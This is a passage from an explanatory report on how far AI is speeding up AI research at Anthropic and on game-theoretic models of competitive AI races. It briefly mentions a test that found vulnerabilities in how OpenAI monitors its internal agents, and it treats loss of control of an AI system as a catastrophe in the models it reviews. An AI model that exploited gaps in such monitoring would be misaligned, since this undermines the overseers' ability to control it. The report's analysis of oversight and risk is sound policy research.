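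Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" after considering other evidence they could not publish, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Even 1.3 would be at the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, which was 1.15 to 1.3. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that a related measure of progress would speed up threefold by 2029.

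### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, AI would have added 80% of the original pace and everything else 20%. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

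According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the cause may instead be reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and reasoning training was the likely cause. Nobody credited coding agents at the time because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

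This would also explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI had already sped up. METR's account of late 2025 is consistent with this explanation. The two explanations differ mainly over what has kept the pace high since then. Benchmark scores alone cannot show which is right, because a better training method and help from AI could produce the same curve. METR saw internal measures that might distinguish between them, but Anthropic did not let it publish those.

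Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but disputes the 80% share. METR ruled out the compute used to train models, whereas Tadepalli looks at the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computers for those tests. After accounting for the growth in experiment compute, he puts AI's share below half.

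Without AI, the extra computers would have been less useful, so one could credit AI with some of their contribution too. But the distinction between AI's contribution and that of the computers matters for policy, because it implies that limits on research compute could slow the acceleration even if nobody restricted the use of AI agents.

### Why faster work brings a smaller gain in progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write code, four to wait for experiments, and two to decide what to try and to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would take six weeks and finish about 1.7 times as fast.

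Researchers can gain more than this by changing how they work. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the size of this effect from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

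Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the two originally took equal time, a standard economic model gives

output = √(code × other work).

If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, and stays between roughly 2.75 and 2.9 whether it substitutes poorly or well. If it substitutes poorly, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so the eightfold rise implies that AI makes coding at least 20 times faster and frees a lot of time for other work. If it substitutes well, researchers spend most of their day coding, and the same rise implies that AI makes coding only about five times faster.

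The next step is from researchers' output to the company's progress, which also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵.

If AI multiplies labour by 2.8 and compute stays the same, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace without more compute. The exponents in this calculation are rough guesses, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. Still, the calculation shows how eight times as much code could produce less than twice the progress.

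The starting figure may also be too high. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote longer code for comparable tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it used to be for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers' output is 1.84 to 2.08 times the old level in a more cautious version of Kwa's model. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, because people use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. However, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it made the other work 1.3 times more productive, his main estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

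Compute therefore limits progress, but it also speeds progress up as it grows. Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress about 1.6 times as fast even if researchers became no more productive. In one of his scenarios, compute grows eightfold over two years while researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. Progress would then be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

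Diminishing returns also slow progress, because easy improvements tend to come first and later ones take more work. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of whether AI's help could outweigh this and make the acceleration sustain itself. A modest difference in how much AI helps can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. As a simplified example, suppose each new AI model makes research 50% faster, but the next step takes 40% more work. The time between models then shrinks by about 7% with each step (1.4/1.5 = 0.93). If each model makes research only 30% faster, the time grows by about 8% instead (1.4/1.3 = 1.08).

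AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, allows for both outcomes. AISI is concerned that capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse could arrive faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. That could happen without a self-sustaining loop, since doubling the pace even once would halve the time available for safety work.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone worried about a runaway process, but it is also among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

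### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published figures that sound more dramatic than METR's. In May 2026 it reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. According to Infobae, an October securities filing put the share for September above 90%. These figures measure how much of the code Claude wrote, not how useful it was or how long the work would have taken without AI. A share already above 90% also has little room to rise, however much the models improve.

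According to the same filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Kwa's two formulas applied to that figure, researchers would be about 6.7 times as productive and progress about 2.8 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. The filing and Kwa's source may count different people or different code, so the comparison is rough. But a gap of this kind would be expected if AI-written code were becoming longer or less useful on average.

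The share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It measures how much responsibility the company has handed to Claude, which could rise quickly without bringing new capabilities any sooner. METR reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

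In informal Slack polls in October, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the survey gave little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

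People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's trial with software developers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. That result is out of date, and METR (2026) believes that developers now get more of a speed-up from AI. METR could not measure the gain well in its later trial, partly because lower pay affected who participated.

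A newer pilot avoids some of these problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the gain over an older model rather than over having no AI, and it covers a single coding task. It is still better evidence than a poll because it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

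Anthropic's public estimate of its overall acceleration has been more cautious than its staff's estimates. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compared this with what METR had disclosed of the private version and found that Anthropic was less certain there. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

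Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning level. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future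 models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders know much less about companies other than Anthropic. METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, presented OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to automate AI research, but their shared ambition doesn't show how much AI has sped up their work. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The vulnerabilities they found in the monitoring matter for safety but don't show how much research the agents do.

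Public benchmark scores give some idea of OpenAI's pace. The clearest change in that pace came in 2024, too early for coding agents to explain it. Google DeepMind's use of AI in its own research is even harder to judge from outside. Better scores show that its models have improved, but not how much AI helped to build them. Applying METR's figure of 2 to the whole industry would be a mistake, especially since the estimate for all developers' models was 1.4.

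### A sceptical reading

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that these findings bring self-improving AI much closer. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check, and that companies now train models specifically on such tasks. Rapid gains on these tasks may not extend to choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed. He also points out that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public, while aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

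His objection to the measure is largely correct. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader ability uncertain. It is also getting harder to tell the best models apart with benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models' research skills. But a computer can easily check whether a hack worked, so an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks could still bring a dangerous capability sooner.

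Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but ignored feedback and kept following approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence that research could not yet run without people. The agents in the public speedrun also did best when they had recent human ideas to build on. But the study is much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which mostly concerns people using AI to do research faster.

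Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but that conflict could favor either a high or a low estimate. A company about to sell shares might want investors to believe that its AI is building better AI. But a high figure also brings Anthropic extra scrutiny under its own safety policy, and its public estimate in August was lower than METR's. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but METR took no payment and controlled the methods and conclusions. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Outsiders still cannot check the redacted evidence, so their confidence in the estimate depends on how much they trust METR.

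### Why the evidence stays secret

METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

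This reason is plausible, and publishing the details might well have sped up the whole industry. But rivalry can harm safety even when nobody skips a test, because companies may withhold what they know about their own acceleration to avoid helping competitors. Governments and the public then have to judge the danger with less information than the companies have. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

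Other AI companies are secretive too. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, TIME, October 2026) covers a report on how companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. Companies also use models internally before the public hears of them, so the research that a new model speeds up may be well under way by the time outsiders can test it.

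METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safer. The check would have given unusually direct evidence of whether a company under competitive pressure was neglecting safety. Anthropic dropped it midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

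## What formal models of AI races predict

Askell and colleagues argued that rivalry can make companies careless. Other researchers have put the argument into mathematics, which forces them to specify what a competitor gains by winning, what it loses in a disaster, and how much speed it gains by taking less care. Nearly all of their models assume that caution slows a competitor down, so they can show when rivalry would lead a rational competitor to take more risk, but not whether real companies face a trade-off between caution and speed.

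In most of the models, the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

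A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The follower then has two options:

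- Overtaking the leader is worth at most *s* − *D*, the chance that the follower's own AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success.

The follower has no reason to overtake if *s* − *D* is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

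With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If neither team has a lead, the winner takes no precautions. The follower never wins in this equilibrium, but the leader gives up safety because the follower is close enough to try to overtake it.

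Armstrong and colleagues also derive the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. Their formulas give these results when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

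More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help them win. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies today know more about where they stand, because they can compare their models with their rivals' on dozens of benchmarks.

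### When the follower is the greater danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* the teams choose once, so a team that is behind cannot wait and catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper about rivalry between states, allows waiting. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

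In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning, so neither needs to risk being caught cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up, but one who is a little behind can still win by cheating. A state in that position is dangerous if it is fairly capable and would hate to lose, and it may push the leader into taking more risk too. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower holds back until it catches up, and a close race is riskier, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

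*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind in a race.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state has a head start. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back while one of them is ahead. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the danger, because both states would then deploy a technology they had been avoiding. Larger improvements still help, since a technology that almost never fails is safe even if everyone uses it. The thresholds depend on illustrative numbers, but a safety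 advance could plausibly encourage faster deployment in AI.

The losers of an AI race may also have dangerous systems. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* so that the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Both sides then take less care, because part of the benefit of one side's caution goes to the other, and each can rely on its rival's precautions instead of taking its own.

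### Two reasons to go too fast

A company can also be careless by moving too fast, even if it never cuts its safety budget. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

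In Gan's model, the hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, occurs if it has not occurred yet. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, which lowers the hazard at each later stage, but it also means that dangerous systems exist for more months. Under Gan's main assumptions, going slower is safer overall.

Gan identifies two reasons why the three companies go faster than is best for them as a group. The first is that they are competing for a commercial prize. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it, but one of the three will win it however fast they all go, so the group gains nothing from the extra speed. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company considers only its own.

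Let *V* be the hazard that the companies would add if all three finished a month earlier. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, the companies would gain only 0.25% from being paid a month sooner, so they would keep slowing down as long as *V* was above 0.25%. A company deciding alone adds only a third of *V*, because the other two do not speed up with it. It gains the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% from a better chance at the prize, so it speeds up until *V*/3 reaches about 2.75%, which puts *V* at about 8.3%. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only when *V* is about 33 times as high as the level that would justify the delay under the common rule.

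The difference in pace is enormous:

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
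| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race rather than predicting one, and calculates how much longer the same companies would take under a common rule.

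The method of fitting also limits what we can infer from the model about causes. Impatience and the hazard externality explain little of the assumed speed, and the model attributes the rest to the contest. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears, but the contest accounts for only 39% if he removes the hazard externality first. These figures fall to 69% and 20% when he assumes that full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

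The model does not work under some assumptions. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, companies do not settle on spending half of their computing power on capability research, however strong or weak the contest between them. The same total danger is concentrated in fewer months, so each month of delay exposes everyone to more of it, and the benefit of delay shrinks. The model also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. Those surveys asked a broader question, and a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than the average future. But someone who thinks the full-speed risk is that low cannot use this model to explain the race.

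The 69-month figure also assumes that each company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the companies do. After 69 months, each company would have about 2,900 times its original computing power, so even 0.06% of the new total would exceed what it started with. Investors seem unlikely to fund this growth if the companies almost stopped improving their products.

Armstrong's and Gan's models both suggest that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power. He contrasts this with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), in which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn divide a fixed pool of resources among more developers and find that the industry shifts resources toward speed. The conclusion therefore does not depend on newcomers increasing total resources. Gan also tries a version in which each new company adds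 its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total. A company may then slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which range from one company to five.

### Publication, pledges and audits

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race to the same pace as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A company that did enough research to bring the finish forward by a month would do so for everyone. It would add the full hazard *V* in return for a gain of 0.25%, which is the same tradeoff the whole group faces under a common rule.

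Actual openness would fall short of the openness in the model, because companies could delay publication to keep a head start, or keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. Its catastrophe is a loss of control, so it does not count the help that those findings might give to criminals or terrorists. Gan's result is a good reason to think that secrecy makes the race worse, but given these omissions it does little to justify publishing everything.

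Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

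Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each company would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could still lower risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by spending all their remaining computing power on capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4%.

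A fall of 21 percentage points would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. But Gan chose the 25% increase himself, and the model does not test whether the audits would produce it or catch a company that ignored its commitments.

### When companies would pace themselves

Companies in Gan's model choose one research share and cannot change it in response to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), determines how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. When either firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

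Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety can keep up. In this model, firms tied at the threshold do this by moving at speed *g*. Pacing costs them money because profits depend on capability. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* when it races and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival races, with *α* larger than *β*. Both firms' profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* if both race, but at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace.

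The comparison is easiest when the hazard has the same value, *λ*, anywhere above the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For each dollar of current profit, the two futures are worth

pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

The hazard works like extra discounting, because profits may end at any time. Pacing is worth more to both firms when

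*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

which means that the hazard they avoid is greater than the profit growth they give up.

However, the fact that both firms would be better off pacing does not mean that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are at hazards of 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
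|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is also the point where pacing becomes more profitable than racing. The two coincide because either firm can secure at least the racing value by itself. A firm that races from a tie is never behind, so it faces the same danger as if both had raced and earns at least as much. If racing is worth more than pacing, neither firm can be held to an agreement to pace.

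The upper boundary, (1 − *g*)*α*, depends on what one firm can achieve alone against a rival that always races. If the firm is level with the rival, slowing down is useless because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. If it is ahead, it can gain a period of safety by staying at the threshold until the rival catches up, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. The pause is worthwhile without cooperation only when the hazard is greater than this, and always racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

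Between the two boundaries, both firms would be richer if they paced, but each still does best to race if it expects the other to race. Neither can fix this by slowing down alone. Each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, such as a shared understanding that if either races, both will race from then on. This is more hopeful than the usual race to the bottom, in which restraint always loses. It also suggests that a public commitment or government encouragement could matter even without penalties, if it changed what the firms expected of each other.

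Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Patience also helps when the hazard rises as capability moves further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race. But pacing is hard to start late, because once capability is far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

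The firms in this model care only about their profits, so a "low" hazard is one that is low compared with the money at stake. It could still be far too high for everyone else. In the example above, a hazard of 0.4 gives a 33% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and the firms still could not keep to an agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they took some of society's losses into account.

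### Whether a worse catastrophe would restrain anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger eventually leads to restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They ask whether a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking, could be in a country's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pauses. *Racing to the Precipice* never counted a disaster as worse than losing to the most hated rival, but this model allows it to be much worse.

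Suppose, in a simplified model, that a state racing against a pausing rival is certain to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and pausing is worth 0.5. A selfish state prefers to pause if *C* is greater than about 2.3, which means the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would put *C* far higher if the catastrophe is human extinction.

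The full model also has less reassuring outcomes. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. Sometimes both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other. In other cases the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe, and the weaker state uses the pause to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing as people take the danger more seriously. Their evidence is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, which do not show what leaders would do in a crisis.

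Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making the catastrophe worse would not slow a race already under way. A catastrophe would hit both players whichever of them caused it, so each player faces the same harm from it whether they race or hold back, and it cancels out of the decision. Only the difference between winning and losing remains, and that favours racing. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not serve as warnings, because they would leave the prize intact.

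The disagreement is over whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back. Suppose a rival will certainly deploy a system with a 30% chance of ending the world. If a player's own choice leaves that 30% unchanged, then, as Tan argues, the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the choice. But if deploying a second system would add an independent 30% chance, the total would rise to 51%, and a player with enough to lose would hold back. Restraint can also influence what the rival does, which makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's argument therefore applies best to the last moments of a race, when both sides have a system ready and expect the other to use it. It is less convincing for a competition that lasts years, in which companies can observe and respond to each other.

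Tan proposes making developers pay for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize, both of which would make rushing less attractive. Sharing the prize fits the work of Armstrong, Stafford and Roussel and their colleagues, who all find that a race is less dangerous when losing is less painful. Making developers pay fits Askell and colleagues' explanation of why drug companies stay careful. In the basic model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety steps move faster but already bear the risk of a setback alone.

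### Public scores and hidden capabilities

The models seem to contradict each other about whether competitors should know how their rivals are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a leader is less safe when it knows a rival is close, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that firms have a harder time restraining themselves when they don't know their rivals' progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first of these results depends on how much a small lead matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one side's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

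1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

In one set of calculations, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. When capabilities are public, rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead, while those who discover that they are far apart relax. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and the relaxing effect outweighs the other.

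The American race to build long-range nuclear missiles shows how secrecy can be dangerous. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public information can also start a race, as it did in 1957 when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest and set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

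*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, links decisiveness to benchmarks. If most benchmark progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, the company with the most computing power can count on staying ahead, and the race is decisive. If progress depends on finding new ideas, a company that is behind may get lucky. The growing importance of algorithmic improvements would then make the race less decisive, though an AI system that reliably found such improvements could make it more decisive.

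Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay allows a larger lead and increases the temptation to race.

In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.9, keeping to the agreement is worth 0.400. Breaking it is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and races too, but close to 0.417 if the rival takes a very long time to notice. The two options are equal if the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice, when the cheating firm would be about 0.3 units of capability ahead. With a hazard of 0.6, they are equal at a delay of only about 0.09, so secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just great enough to justify pacing. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, the firms can sustain pacing however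 long the delay, although racing also remains possible.

The contradiction mostly comes from differences in what competitors can do with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. It has no later round in which to respond if a rival breaks an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact continually, and each uses what it learns about the other to check that both are keeping to the agreed pace. In Gan's model, companies publish their findings, so rivals catch up with the leader instead of just learning that it is ahead.

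None of these models includes a leaderboard, so any lesson for benchmarks is an inference. A leaderboard shows who is ahead and by how much, and this information makes a close and decisive race more dangerous. It usually covers only models that companies have chosen to submit or release, so it reveals little about the internal systems a company would use to cheat on an agreement. It also doesn't include the methods behind the scores, so it doesn't help trailing companies catch up. On this reasoning, publishing a leaderboard is a poor way to improve safety through openness.

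The harm from publishing benchmark scores is probably modest, because it depends on small leads being worth a lot, and a one-point lead on a leaderboard often reflects luck and may win few customers. Hiding the scores would not achieve much, because companies can test each other's released models. The formal models give a stronger reason to disclose companies' internal progress than to hide public scores. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work within companies and report on capabilities before deployment. If the purpose is to detect cheating, the evaluators might need to reveal only whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace, and not a ranking that would let the leader see how close its rival is.

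## Experiments with people playing a race

Formal models describe what a rational competitor would do, but real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to compete in simple games, and AI researchers have run longer strategy games with people who work in the field. The results give some support to the claim that rivalry makes people careless. In the experiment closest to an AI race, players took more risks after a rival did, but the evidence that falling behind made them reckless is weak.

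### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which appeared in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. The rules were:

- Safe moves a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
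- If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20% chance of ending.
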